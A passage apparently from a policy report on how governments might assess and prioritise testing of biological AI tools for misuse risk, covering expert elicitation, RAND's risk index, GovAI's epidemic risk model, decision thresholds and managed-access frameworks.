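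The experts then receive feedback, which usually includes the range of the group's answers and the reasons behind them. Feedback is most useful when someone has misread the question or doesn't know about a relevant study. Three months after the first survey, FRI told its forecasters the trial's results and what the others had predicted, and 65 of the 77 answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the forecasts moved much closer together.

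In the first survey, before the estimates converged, the middle half ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference. FRI gave participants the evidence and one another's forecasts together, so it is unclear how much of the convergence came from learning and how much from conformity. Conformity makes an estimate look more certain without making it more accurate.

Feedback also requires people to discuss the subject, which is not always safe. FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts to forecast the greatest dangers to humanity. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* explains that the organisers asked the question about engineered pathogens in a separate survey rather than in the main tournament because of information hazards. This reduced the danger of spreading harmful ideas, but it also meant that participants could not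 correct one another's mistakes on that question during the main tournament.

Organisers should choose how to combine the experts' estimates before they see them, because for small probabilities the method matters a great deal. If three experts answer 0.005%, 0.3% and 1%, the median is 0.3%, the ordinary average is 0.435%, and the geometric mean (the cube root of the three numbers multiplied together) is about 0.11%. The highest estimate has the most influence on the average, while one very low estimate can pull the geometric mean down sharply.

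They can also give more weight to people who have done well on questions with known answers. If three experts estimate a tool's success rate at 5%, 20% and 60%, the plain average is 28%. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, based on their past accuracy, the combined estimate is

0.6 × 5% + 0.3 × 20% + 0.1 × 60% = 15%.

FRI similarly scored respondents on 12 questions from the trial survey and picked out the best 20%. This group of 15 contained ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. Its median estimate for a large outbreak was 0.18% at first and 0.10% after the results, lower than the whole sample's both times. The lower estimates might reflect better judgement, or they might reflect a habit of giving low numbers, which would have raised scores on those 12 questions because the trial's main results were lower than most people expected.

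The test questions therefore have to resemble the judgement that matters, and several should have answers higher than specialists would expect. For biological tools, organisers could ask specialists to predict laboratory results that a team has measured but not yet published, or how long a newcomer will take to install a program. Accurate predictions would be a reason to trust those specialists' views on maturity and availability, but a weaker reason to trust their views on terrorism.

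### When the whole panel has the same gap

All these techniques work on differences between experts, so they can't correct a mistake that everyone makes. Suppose that each expert's rating contains a personal error of typical size s, which varies independently from one person to the next, and an error b that all of them share. The typical error of the average of n experts is then

√(b² + s²/n).

If experts' independent errors have a standard deviation of 1 point on a rating scale, and the experts also share an error of half a point, a single expert is typically wrong by 1.12 points. The average of a panel of 13 is typically wrong by 0.57 points, and that of a panel of 100 by 0.51. Recruiting more people of the same kind soon helps little because it doesn't reduce the shared error. Adding a few people with different knowledge may reduce it.

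A European Delphi study shows how the members of a panel can come to share a gap. Sabra, Frieß and colleagues (2026), in *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology*, consulted 13 biosecurity experts from German-speaking countries on how synthetic biology, AI and other new technologies might contribute to biological weapons. In a careful procedure, two interviewers questioned each expert individually without showing them the questions in advance, and two rounds of surveys and two workshops followed. In one workshop, the experts revisited questions they had disagreed on, partly to avoid a false consensus.

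The researchers deliberately left out specialists in the other technologies because their focus was biosecurity. They found some participants through referrals from others, which they knew can produce a like-minded group. The panel still had to judge which technologies were most relevant, and it put AI protein design tools among the top three. That ranking may well be right, but if it is wrong, further rounds would not have revealed the error, because nobody on the panel built such tools. The interviews and workshops took place in 2024, so the panel's knowledge of AI was about two years old when the paper appeared in April 2026.

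The definition of consensus matters in any study of this kind, because a reader who sees only the word could easily give weak and strong agreement the same weight. Sabra and colleagues generally required at least 75% of the experts to choose the same answer on a scale, but also recognised a "weak tendential consensus" when 75% of the answers fell within three adjacent points. Most of their scales had five points. If 12 people, the number who took the surveys, chose points on such a scale at random, they would meet this weaker standard about 54% of the time. They would meet the researchers' intermediate standard, 75% within two adjacent points, only about 6% of the time.

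Sometimes only one laboratory has the knowledge an assessor needs. The National Academies committee that assessed biological tools in March 2025 could have used every technique described here and still not known how the phage experiment would turn out. The scientists doing such work could tell an assessor what they have found, but they may not want to discuss unpublished results, and they have a stake in how their model is rated.

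## Choosing which tools to test

When neither published papers nor experts can establish what a tool can do, a government has to decide whether to test it. Smith and colleagues argued against starting with tests, but they also described how a broad assessment could lead to a few well-chosen tests.

### From reading to testing and back

The assessors first review a wide range of biological tools and identify the categories that look risky. A category needs testing only if the literature and the experts don't provide enough information to decide what to do about it. In that case, red-teamers try out tools from the category and look for harmful output. Their findings shape an automated evaluation, which testers can repeat on later tools. The automated results may raise new questions for the red-teamers, such as whether a model that gives harmful information in one area also does so in another.

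This order makes sense because the people who write an automated test have to know what to measure. Suppose published papers report that a group of tools can redesign the enzymes in laundry detergent, but nobody knows whether they also work on a more worrying family of proteins. A red team tries them on harmless members of that family and finds that they succeed only when the user supplies a closely related protein as a template. The team can then write a repeatable test that uses 50 harmless proteins, with and without templates. If a new tool passes without templates two years later, the red team has a reason to examine it by hand.

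CLTR borrowed the sequence from work on chatbots, and parts of it fit biological tools poorly. Smith and colleagues describe red-teaming as an attempt to elicit harmful information, but many of these tools return only a biological sequence or a score. Red-teamers therefore need the skill to prepare unusual inputs and recognise worrying outputs.

The Global Risk Index completed the first stage in 2025. On another slide marked as not cleared for public release, Zakaria recommends urgent evaluations and red-teaming of the priority tools. Nobody seems to have published results from such tests, so the later stages are still a proposal.

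### A list of tools and a set of warning signs

An assessment can guide testing by listing existing tools or categories to test and by identifying features that help predict which future tools will need testing, and Smith and colleagues hoped for both.

Testers can easily act on a list because they can download many of the tools on it. But the list goes out of date as developers release new tools, and it comes too late to influence the release of any open tool already on it.

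A tool's features could help identify which tools to test before release. A funder might, for instance, require a test for any planned tool that will generate new sequences instead of scoring existing ones. A useful feature must be visible early and distinguish dangerous tools from the rest. Citation counts become available too late, and Halstead considers it an open question how much training compute reveals about biological tools.

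It would be difficult to find better features from the Index alone, because it has only 13 Red tools. Suppose analysts compare them with the other 44 on 20 unrelated features that have nothing to do with danger, and each feature has a 5% chance of appearing to matter by coincidence. The chance that at least one will appear to matter is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

The analysts should therefore choose a few plausible features in advance and check them on a fresh set of tools.

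The ratings also reflect the assessors' beliefs. If assessors tend to give high ratings to tools that generate sequences, analysts will find that generating sequences predicts a Red rating, whether or not such tools are more dangerous. Test results would provide independent evidence. A government could test some of the tools on the list, along with a few that received lower ratings, and use the results to learn which features matter.

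### Starting from capabilities

A different approach starts with the harm a tool could enable. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (*PLOS Computational Biology*, 2025), Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues argue that evaluations should first address capabilities with large-scale consequences. They are most concerned about anything that could lead to a pandemic in people or a similar event in animals or plants.

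Pannu and colleagues draw on decades of debate about laboratory research that could be misapplied. US policy already sorts such research into categories, and they match each category with examples of what an AI model might do. Specialists would then turn each capability into a test suited to the type of model. Developers would run the tests before release and compare the results with thresholds set in advance. A model that crossed a threshold would trigger an agreed response, such as restricted access.

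Pannu and colleagues prefer to focus on capabilities rather than the lists of named pathogens that much biosecurity regulation relies on. Such lists make rules easy to follow, but biologists can now transfer traits between organisms, and a list cannot include an organism that does not exist yet. Lists can also make people less watchful for new dangers.

One reason to put large-scale harm first is that nobody can test every model for every possible misuse. Toxins and pathogens that don't spread can hurt many people, but the damage is self-limiting, while a contagious pathogen can keep spreading. Pannu and colleagues acknowledge that this priority differs from traditional biosafety, which focuses more on smaller, more common accidents.

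Testers who start from capabilities can prepare for something that no tool can do yet. Developers had fully achieved and scientifically validated only one of the article's examples. A literature review at the time would have found much more about that one than about the others.

But a government can't tell from a list of capabilities which of more than a thousand tools to test, so somebody still has to read about the tools. The approach also gives low priority to tools that could cause serious local harm, and it can miss a capability that nobody thought to list. A broad assessment is more likely to find such a capability because the assessors read about whatever developers have built. However, it may miss capabilities that nobody has demonstrated, and the assessors may spend much of their time on tools that could never do much damage.

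This approach leaves out accessibility, which the risk tiers in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* include. Pannu and colleagues have some reason to omit it, since they want developers to test models before deciding who may use them, but a government choosing among released tools should consider it.

Halstead's proposal combines the two approaches by searching the literature for capabilities listed in advance. This seems the most practical choice for a government with few testers, provided it reserves some of their time for tools that don't match any listed capability.

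Neither approach deals well with combinations of AI agents and biological tools. According to the Frontier Model Forum, non-experts might use agents to assemble or adapt new tools for narrow tasks. A tool that someone recently made this way for private use would not appear in any paper or registry.

Testers could select agents instead of tools. *BioTIER* mentions a benchmark called ABLE that measures how language models use protein design tools. There are few leading general-purpose models, so testers could give each one a varied set of biological tools and see what it can do with them. They would still have to decide which tools to include.

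### What testing in two stages costs and misses

An example with invented numbers shows what a government gains and loses by assessing tools from the literature before testing any. The government knows of 1,000 tools, 20 of which are dangerous. Assessing a tool takes two person-days, testing one takes 60, and the test is always right. Testing every tool would take 60,000 person-days, or about 270 years for one person.

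Suppose the government instead assesses every tool and tests only those that the assessors flag. The assessors catch 80% of the dangerous tools, which is 16, and wrongly flag 10% of the other 980, which is 98. Testers then examine 114 tools, and the total is

1,000 × 2 + 114 × 60 = 8,840 person-days.

This costs about 15% as much as testing everything. One in seven of the tools the testers receive is dangerous, compared with one in fifty overall. But the assessors have missed four dangerous tools, which nobody will test.

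The government could look for those four by testing a random sample of the 886 unflagged tools. A sample of 50 would take another 3,000 person-days, and the expected number of dangerous tools in it is only

50 × 4 / 886 ≈ 0.2.

The sample would also be weak evidence of how many dangerous tools the assessors had caught. It would contain no dangerous tool about 79% of the time if they had caught 80% of them, and about 56% of the time if they had caught only half.

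The next table varies how many dangerous tools the assessors catch and how many harmless ones they flag by mistake.

| Dangerous tools caught | Harmless tools flagged | Tools tested | Total person-days | Dangerous tools missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 108 | 8,480 | 10 |
| 80% | 10% | 114 | 8,840 | 4 |
| 95% | 10% | 117 | 9,020 | 1 |
| 95% | 30% | 313 | 20,780 | 1 |

If the false alarm rate stays at 10%, the share of dangerous tools that assessors catch hardly affects the cost of testing, because each extra one caught adds just one test. A government therefore could not tell from its spending whether its assessors were missing one dangerous tool or ten.

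In practice, assessors who try to catch more dangerous tools usually flag more harmless ones too, as in the last row. Compared with the 80% row, testing the flagged tools finds three more dangerous ones but takes an extra 11,940 person-days, or about 4,000 for each. That is a lot of work, but testing all 886 unflagged tools would take more than 13,000 person-days for each of the four dangerous ones found. A government worried about missing dangerous tools should therefore ask its assessors to flag more doubtful cases before it pays for random tests.

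The catch rate also gives every miss the same weight. Suppose two of the 20 dangerous tools could contribute to a pandemic and the other 18 could cause only local harm. Assessors who caught 16 of the 18 and neither of the two would still have a catch rate of 80%. Measuring performance on the worst capabilities separately would be better, and would fit the priorities of Pannu and colleagues.

Even the less labor-intensive plan takes about 40 person-years, more than a small team could manage quickly. The UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab could do this work. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, the lab has £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. One of its aims is to ensure that AI does not help anyone build a biological weapon, and its work on this could include testing biological tools. The lab will also use AI to speed up medical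 research, so only part of the money will go to safety.

### Why the riskiest tool may not come first

Testing a flagged tool is most useful when the assessors are unsure about the tool and the result could change how somebody handles it. The riskiest tools are therefore not always the best ones to test first, since a tool can be plainly dangerous and everyone may already agree on how to handle it.

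One such decision is who may use a tool. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes four risk levels. Developers would release only tools at the lowest level fully and openly. At the other levels, users would have to show that they are legitimate, with stricter requirements for riskier tools. A developer could relax these requirements if it kept the model on its own servers and let people send requests to it, because it could then monitor use and keep safeguards in place.

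The boundary between the lowest level and the next matters most, since a developer cannot take back an open release. A test that could move a tool across that boundary is more useful than one that confirms a tool's place at the highest level.

Assessors can roughly estimate the value of a test, again using invented numbers. Suppose that releasing a dangerous tool openly and restricting a safe one are equally bad mistakes, each causing a loss of 100. Assessors think that tool X has a 95% chance of being dangerous and tool Y a 50% chance. Without a test, the developer should restrict X, and the 5% chance that X is safe gives an expected loss of 5. For Y, the expected loss is 50 whether the developer releases or restricts it. A perfect test would prevent these losses, so it would be worth 5 for X and 50 for Y, even though X is more likely to be dangerous.

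A realistic test makes the difference even larger. If the test is right 80% of the time and classes X as safe, the chance that X is dangerous is still

(0.95 × 0.2) / (0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8) ≈ 83%.

The developer should restrict X whatever the test result, so the test has no value for this decision. For Y, the same test reduces the expected loss from 50 to 20.

Releasing a dangerous tool and restricting a safe one are unlikely to be equally bad. If the first does ten times as much damage as the second, the developer should restrict any tool with more than a 1 in 11 (about 9%) chance of being dangerous. The tools most worth testing are then those near that threshold, which many people would call fairly safe. In the Index, some Amber tools might therefore be worth testing before some Red ones.

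A Red tool may still be worth testing, for example if its rating depends on one doubtful paper or the developer wants to know whether a proposed safeguard works. If the tool is already open, a test can't undo the release but might affect plans for its successor.

The test also has to address what the assessors are unsure about. If they disagree about whether a tool's predictions are accurate, a comparison with laboratory measurements may settle the matter. If they disagree about whether an amateur could install the tool, they need to watch amateurs try.

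Setting thresholds in advance, as Pannu and colleagues recommend, helps expose pointless tests. If the people responsible write down what they would do after each possible result and the action is always the same, they can probably skip the test. Pannu and colleagues give a reason to make some exceptions, which is that showing that the vast majority of biological models lack the worrying capabilities would be very informative for the whole field, even if it changed nothing for most of the models tested.

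### RAND's planned Observatory

RAND wants the planned successor to the Global Risk Index, the Risk Index Observatory, to keep finding and assessing new tools.

RAND plans to use automated web searches to detect new tools soon after they appear. A language model specialised in the field will read their technical descriptions, do a preliminary risk screening and help decide which tools experts should review first. The assessments will cover each tool's capabilities, accessibility and potential for misuse. Trusted government users will have access to detailed dashboards, and the platform will give early warning of new high-risk capabilities.

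RAND also plans a calculator for developers. They will enter their model's characteristics and release plans, and receive an estimate of its risk and suggestions for voluntary safeguards. Carter and Butchello point out that developers have had few resources to work out which tools may pose a risk. A calculator could fill part of this gap while a developer can still change the release. RAND stresses that the calculator will not certify that a model is safe.

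Most of this does not seem to be running yet. A listing on RAND's *Terrorism Risk Management* page, dated 1 June 2026, describes the Observatory in the present tense as a "continuously updated" platform. But on the more detailed project page, RAND says it is still "developing" the Observatory and describes the searches, the language model and the calculator in the future tense. For now, the Index of 2025 is the main finished product. Elsewhere, NTI publishes a regular series of horizon scans on AI and biology. The spring 2026 edition reports steady, incremental progress in biological tools.

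There also appears to be no published validation of the Observatory's methods. The language model's accuracy will matter a lot, especially if experts never look at the tools it ranks low. In the earlier example, suppose a language model screens the 1,000 tools first and sends the experts 90% of the dangerous ones and 30% of the rest. The experts then assess 312 tools instead of 1,000. If they perform as before, the total work falls from 8,840 person-days to about 3,250, while the expected number of missed dangerous tools rises from 4 to 5.6. The time saved might justify the extra misses, but nobody can judge that without knowing the real percentages.

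The nearest evidence comes from another field. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared language models with experts at judging research on microbes that cause cancer. GPT-5 models agreed best with the experts, though they tended to rate reliability and strength of evidence slightly lower. They also missed some problems that the experts found, including contradictions and weaknesses in method. When models screened papers more leniently, they missed fewer relevant ones but agreed less with the experts.

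For a first filter, missing fewer tools is probably worth some disagreement, because experts can reject false alarms later. But the study's result may not apply to misuse, because its models rated the quality of papers, while RAND's model will have to identify harmful uses that a tool's developers may never have mentioned.

To validate the language model, RAND could start with the 57 tools it has already assessed. It could give the model the tools' descriptions without the ratings and count how many of the 13 Red tools the model identifies. Even a perfect score would leave considerable doubt, since a model that catches only 79% of such tools would find all 13 about 5% of the time. That score would also show only that the model's results match the Index, so RAND would need some direct test results to learn whether either is right.

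The calculator needs the same kind of evidence. RAND promises a "calibrated" estimate, which normally means that about 20% of the tools given a 20% chance of being dangerous turn out to be dangerous. With few test results available, RAND may have to calibrate the estimate against expert ratings. Developers could also change their answers to the calculator until the estimate falls. This would be useful if it led them to choose a safer release, but not if they only described the same tool more favourably.

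## When the findings are enough to decide on

Smith and colleagues thought a test was unlikely to be justified when the literature and experts already give a government enough information to decide. They did not say how much information is enough, and the amount depends on what the government is deciding.

A government has enough information when no further evidence it could realistically obtain would change its decision, or when a better decision would be worth less than the evidence. It should therefore look for more only if

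expected loss avoided by deciding better > cost of the evidence + hazard of producing it.

Evidence can meet this standard and still leave a lot of doubt. Suppose officials think a tool has a 60% chance of being dangerous. If they would fund research into safeguards at any chance above 5%, a test that moved their estimate to 30% or 90% would not change that decision. They may still know far too little to take the tool away from the thousands of scientists who use it.

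Sometimes nobody can safely obtain the missing evidence, for instance because getting it would require making a dangerous virus. The government then has to decide using the evidence it has. Leaving the tool alone is also a decision, and a harmful one if the tool turns out to be dangerous.

### Four decisions

In the simplest case, a measure is worthwhile if

p × h × e > c,

where p is the chance that the tool is dangerous, h is the harm to expect from a dangerous tool, e is the share of that harm the measure would prevent, and c is the cost of the measure, including lost benefits. The chance of danger therefore has to exceed c / (h × e). The next table uses invented costs and sets h at 1,000.

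| Measure | Cost | Share of harm prevented | Chance of danger needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund research into safeguards | 1 | 5% | 2% |
| Issue voluntary guidance | 10 | 10% | 10% |
| Restrict access to one tool | 150 | 50% | 30% |

The decision to fund research into safeguards requires the least evidence. If the worry turns out to be mistaken, the government has wasted some money, but the results may still be useful for other tools. The Global Risk Index is probably enough for this decision even if half of its Red ratings are wrong.

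To write useful guidance, officials also need to know which features of a tool should worry its developer. Carter and Butchello suggest three: training on new experimental data instead of public data, the ability to produce working designs unlike anything in nature, and the ability to generalise across many organisms. Poor guidance could lead hundreds of teams to spend time on pointless checks, though developers can ignore advice they find unsuitable.

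Restricting one tool requires evidence about that tool. Officials have to show that it has the worrying capability, that free alternatives do not already offer it, and that the restriction would stop at least some of the people who might misuse it. A rating for the whole category can't establish any of this. A restriction would also mostly hinder scientists who have done nothing wrong.

A rule that developers must get approval before release covers tools that nobody has seen yet. Suppose developers release 200 tools a year in some category, four of them dangerous, and each application imposes a burden of 20 units in paperwork and delay, for a total of 4,000. If the rule prevents 2,000 units of harm, half of what the four dangerous tools would cause, its burden is twice its benefit. With better evidence, officials might define a narrower class of 40 tools that still includes all four, which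 would reduce the burden to 800 units. They would also need a reliable way to tell the dangerous applications from the others, and both the definition and the method would have to survive a legal challenge.

This order has exceptions. Requiring approval for a handful of tools a year could do less damage than withdrawing one program that thousands of laboratories depend on.

There is also an argument for moving to compulsory measures sooner. *AI and biosecurity* (2024) points out that society doesn't rely on scientists' voluntary agreements to protect research subjects or to keep live Ebola virus secure. It argues that voluntary assessment of biological models will not be enough, because academics are under pressure to publish quickly, developers lack expertise in biosecurity and there is no standard way to evaluate the risks. If so, guidance may prevent much less harm than officials hope.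 By the table's figures, guidance that prevented 1% of the harm instead of 10% would be worthwhile only for a tool certain to be dangerous. That weakens the case for guidance, but it doesn't provide the evidence a good approval rule would need.

### What a capability rating leaves out

A capability rating is not enough to classify a tool as dangerous or safe, the only two categories in the formula. Carter and Butchello say that the risk of misuse also depends on how likely someone is to succeed in using the tool to cause harm. To judge this, an assessor needs to know about the bottlenecks in weapons development, the other resources an attacker could use, and the abilities and motives of possible attackers. Many developers have no access to this expertise.

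Motives matter because few people who could carry out a biological attack want to. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet the deadliest biological attack in modern US history is the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. A tool that makes many more people capable may therefore add few attackers. But according to Steph Batalis of CSET, there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history. That is too few to tell whether lack of knowledge or something else has held people back.

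Even someone with the motive and a good design has to obtain materials, do the laboratory work and avoid attention. The University of Cambridge quotes the National Academies' finding that AI-enabled biological tools do not necessarily reduce the barriers between a digital design and a physical product. A tool can deserve a high capability rating without removing any of these barriers.

The rating also omits what people would lose if they could no longer use the tool. The UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), a progress report on the strategy of that name, describes a vaccine from the University of Cambridge as the first designed entirely by AI. It is meant to protect against whole families of viruses, including mutated strains. Restricting the kinds of tools that vaccine designers use could delay such work, and the delay would lead to more deaths if a pandemic came first.

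Smaller losses add up too. If 1,000 scientists each spend two extra days getting permission to use a program, they lose 2,000 working days, or about nine years of one person's work. Checks on users may also favour established, well-funded institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South, a concern raised by several people Carter and Butchello consulted.

The Index was never meant to cover all this. Zakaria lists threat modelling and cost-benefit analysis as future work.

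### From capability to risk in GovAI's model

Luca Righetti's GovAI report lays out the steps from a capability to an estimate of risk. It covers only the threat of one to five people engineering a virus and causing an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths. It excludes states and larger groups.

The model has six parameters:

1. how many people there are with a given level of training
2. what share of them could make a virus in a laboratory
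3. what share the authorities or other obstacles would stop
4. what share would try in a given year
5. how likely an attack is to grow into an epidemic
6. how many people would die if it did

Righetti estimated each of these, then changed some of the estimates to represent AI systems that pass the two thresholds in his main scenario. The first threshold is the 10-point rise, mentioned earlier, in the share of science and engineering graduates who could do the laboratory work, in this case making a virus as complex as influenza. The second is helping people produce attack plans that a panel of experts judges satisfactory. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the report and gave their own estimates. The ranges in brackets are 90% intervals.

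| | Baseline | With AI past both thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| People who could engineer a virus (Righetti) | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic (Righetti) | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic (reviewers) | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Expected deaths a year (Righetti) | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| Expected deaths a year (reviewers) | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

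The increase from 0.1% to 0.6% quoted earlier comes from GovAI's summary page and matches the reviewers' medians. Righetti's own estimate is higher.

In his model, the number of capable people rises elevenfold, but the chance of an epidemic rises only about sevenfold. This is because most of the newly capable people don't have a doctorate in laboratory biology, and he assumes that people without one are less likely to try.

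A Red rating for a biological tool is at most evidence about the second of the six numbers, and an assessor would still have to estimate how many people could do the work only because of the tool. A tool that designs something new might instead affect the fifth and sixth numbers. In Righetti's scenario where AI also helps discover dangerous viruses, his central estimate rises to 50,000 deaths a year, with a range from 3,000 to 984,000.

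Estimates with ranges this wide can still show that a cheap measure is worthwhile, though they may not settle whether an expensive one is. Righetti values the 12,000 extra deaths a year in his main scenario at about $100 billion, so a measure that prevented a tenth of them would save about $10 billion a year. If the measure cost $1 billion a year, it would be worthwhile on the central estimate, but not if the true risk were a hundredth as large. If it cost $10 million a year, it would be worthwhile in both cases.

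### Tests leave a similar gap

Direct tests of AI systems don't supply most of these numbers either. In June 2025 Epoch AI examined how eight AI companies had tested their language models for biological risk. It concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that the models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons.

Models had reached very high scores on most of the published question sets, which made the results hard to interpret. A model that does badly on such questions probably adds little risk, but one that does well may or may not be useful in a laboratory. Outsiders could not judge many of the other tests. One company apparently set its threshold for serious concern at a fivefold improvement on a baseline score of 25%, which would be 125%, and had not published the range of possible scores. Four of the eight companies had released no information on whether they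 tested for biological risk.

The tests also barely covered the physical obstacles that sceptics emphasise, such as hands-on skill and access to a laboratory. Epoch AI thought that sceptics might exaggerate the importance of hands-on skill, but that only laboratory studies could answer their objections. SecureBio produces some of the best-known tests, but its *2025 in Review* also calls the relationship between test scores and real-world risk an open question.

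Epoch AI thought that Anthropic was largely justified in adding stricter protections to its Claude Opus 4 model. Anthropic could no longer clearly rule out that the model was dangerous, though it had not shown that the model was. Google DeepMind and OpenAI made similar decisions for similar reasons, according to *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a summary of the International AI Safety Report. This evidence was enough to justify precautions that left the models on sale, but it would have been a poor basis for banning them.

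The trial of 153 novices described earlier came closer to measuring uplift. The share who completed the core tasks did not differ significantly between those with language models (5.2%) and those without (6.6%). But the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, according to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026).

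Other results suggest that the models helped a little. The group with language models did better on four of the five individual tasks, and 69% of its members grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the other group. It was also ahead on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the trial, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

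The trial is weak evidence about a doubling but quite informative about GovAI's first threshold. A standard calculation from the numbers of participants who succeeded gives a 95% interval for the models' effect of roughly −10 to +7 percentage points, which excludes an increase of 10 points. The trial doesn't match the threshold exactly, since most participants were undergraduates and the tasks only modelled the real work, but the models of mid-2025 probably had not crossed that threshold for people like these in eight weeks.

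The result is much weaker evidence about later models, or about people with more time and determination. The trial may also overstate what novices could do alone, because the researchers provided a fully equipped laboratory, divided the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. The trial didn't test biological AI tools, and no comparable trial of them seems to exist.

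### Secrecy and the right to reply

The Index does not name the tools it rated, which makes it less useful to anyone looking for a dangerous one. But it also means that a developer can't correct a mistake in a rating, and outsiders can't check whether the assessors read the right paper or compared the tool with the best alternative. Both the literature and experts can mislead assessors in ways that only someone who knows the tool would notice.

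How much this matters depends on what the rating is used for. If a government uses the Index only to decide how much to spend on safeguards research, a few wrong ratings will do little damage and nobody needs to know the names. If it wants to restrict a tool, it has to tell the developer anyway, and the developer should be able to see and answer the reasons before the decision.

Developers can reply privately much earlier. With 13 Red tools, assessors would have to contact at most 13 teams, send each one the evidence on its own tool, and ask for corrections and unpublished results. They should change a rating only for reasons they can verify. Developers would also learn from the message that specialists consider their tool worrying, and someone might leak it. That risk seems acceptable because developers already know better than anyone what their own tool can do.

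Researchers have shared sensitive findings in several ways without publishing everything. Epoch AI leaves details of safeguards out of its published catalogue of biological models, but researchers with a legitimate interest can request them. After a study of how well DNA companies screen their orders, Microsoft and IBBIS, an international biosecurity body, set up tiered access to the more sensitive data and tools, according to Carter and Butchello. For the novice trial, an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts assessed the risks of publication and authorised it. Two funders had a representative on the board, so it was not wholly independent.

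For a tool index, independent reviewers could rate a sample of the tools again without seeing the original ratings, and the team could publish how often the two agreed. The figure needs a baseline. Two assessors who gave out Red, Amber and "no immediate action" at random, in the same proportions as the Index, would agree on 38% of tools. If they actually agreed on 80%, they would have achieved

(80 − 38) / (100 − 38) ≈ 68%

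of the possible agreement beyond chance. This number would tell outsiders a good deal about reliability without identifying a single tool. It would not reveal an error that both sets of assessors shared, so the reviewers should include people from other fields and countries.

Confidentiality can also hide poor work. Epoch AI suspects that AI companies omit some details of their tests for reasons other than safety, because details such as the range of possible scores are unlikely to help an attacker. Assessors of biological tools can publish their rating scales, their rule for combining ratings, their funding sources and the results of any review, and withhold only the names and the reasoning about particular misuses.

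### What governments and developers have done

The clearest practical use of the Index so far is in the managed-access framework that Carter and Butchello wrote for NTI. They adapted the Index's descriptions of potential misuse for eight types of tool, so that developers can compare their tools with these descriptions and choose one of four risk levels. The framework is meant for developers who cannot get a full risk assessment, and Carter and Butchello accept that a capability rating is only a starting point.

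At the second level, a developer who wants to share the full model would check a user's email address and institution. At the third, the developer would also verify the user's identity, links to the scientific community and reason for wanting the tool. The fourth level adds a check of the user's plans for a specific project. A wrong rating therefore usually means some paperwork for a legitimate user, which is one reason to accept weaker evidence for this kind of restriction than for a ban. Small academic groups may still struggle to keep running the checks for years, so Carter and Butchello want funders to pay for shared platforms that run them on the groups' behalf.

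Few developers have adopted any safeguards. The International AI Safety Report gives a figure of 3% of 375 tools with safeguards, which probably comes from an Epoch AI dataset. In *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, Villalobos and Atanasov reported safeguards in fewer than 3% of more than 360 models, though the most capable models tended to have more safeguards. Epoch AI found documented safeguards in 3.2% of the 1,196 models in its larger catalogue. Over half of the models with safeguards were leading language models. Excluding leading language models, the share was only 1.4%, or fewer than 20 models.

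These percentages do not mean that 97% of biological tools are unsafe. Many can do so little harm that they need no safeguards, and some developers may have taken precautions without describing them. Epoch AI also did not assess whether the existing safeguards work. The share of high-risk tools with effective safeguards would be more useful, but nobody seems to have published it.

As far as published statements show, UK ministers have not committed to the regular assessment that CLTR recommended in 2024. The department that Smith and colleagues wanted to lead the work does not set the thresholds for biological danger. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament from January 2026, the minister Kanishka Narayan explained that the Home Office, the Foreign Office, the Cabinet Office and the Ministry of Defence manage those risks between them. An assessment by one department would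 therefore need agreement from others before it could trigger any action.

In April a member of Parliament asked about requiring independent safety assessments before developers build AI systems with dangerous offensive capabilities. Narayan replied that the government believes in regulating the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use, and that the AI Security Institute's role is to build the evidence. Point-of-use regulation works for a hospital using a diagnostic program, because the hospital has a regulator, but it is harder to apply to someone who downloads a protein design model at home and intends to break the law.

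UK AISI does study biological risk. In a job advertisement that closed in September 2026, it describes a chemical and biological team that researches what AI systems can do and how well technical safeguards work. The government also has influence through research grants, and a funder, unlike an assessor of published tools, can act before a tool exists. UKRI, the UK's main public research funder, sets out the safeguards it expects in its *Policy statement on biological and biomedical research with potential misuse risk*, which it updated in June 2026.

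In July 2026 the UK Government acknowledged that technology was moving faster than traditional policy, "creating gaps in oversight, biological security regulation, and preparedness". This was a general judgement about the field, not a response to the ratings of particular tools.

Other governments have not gone much further. A report from Harvard's Belfer Center describes American safeguards for leading AI models as mostly voluntary. Peppin et al. (2025) note that the EU's AI Act refers to biological risks in connection with general-purpose models, so it does little about a specialised tool from a university laboratory. After a tabletop exercise on a fictional engineered pandemic at the 2025 Munich Security Conference, O'Prey and Teran's *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* called for national AI safety institutes and funding for safeguards research, and warned against unduly constraining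 science. An invented scenario can expose weaknesses in a government's plans, but it is not evidence of how likely the event is.

### After an open release

Once a tool is freely available, better evidence about its danger may no longer change what a government can do about it. In the earlier table, restricting a tool was worthwhile above a 30% chance of danger because the restriction prevented half the harm. If copies are already so widespread that it would prevent only 5%, the threshold becomes

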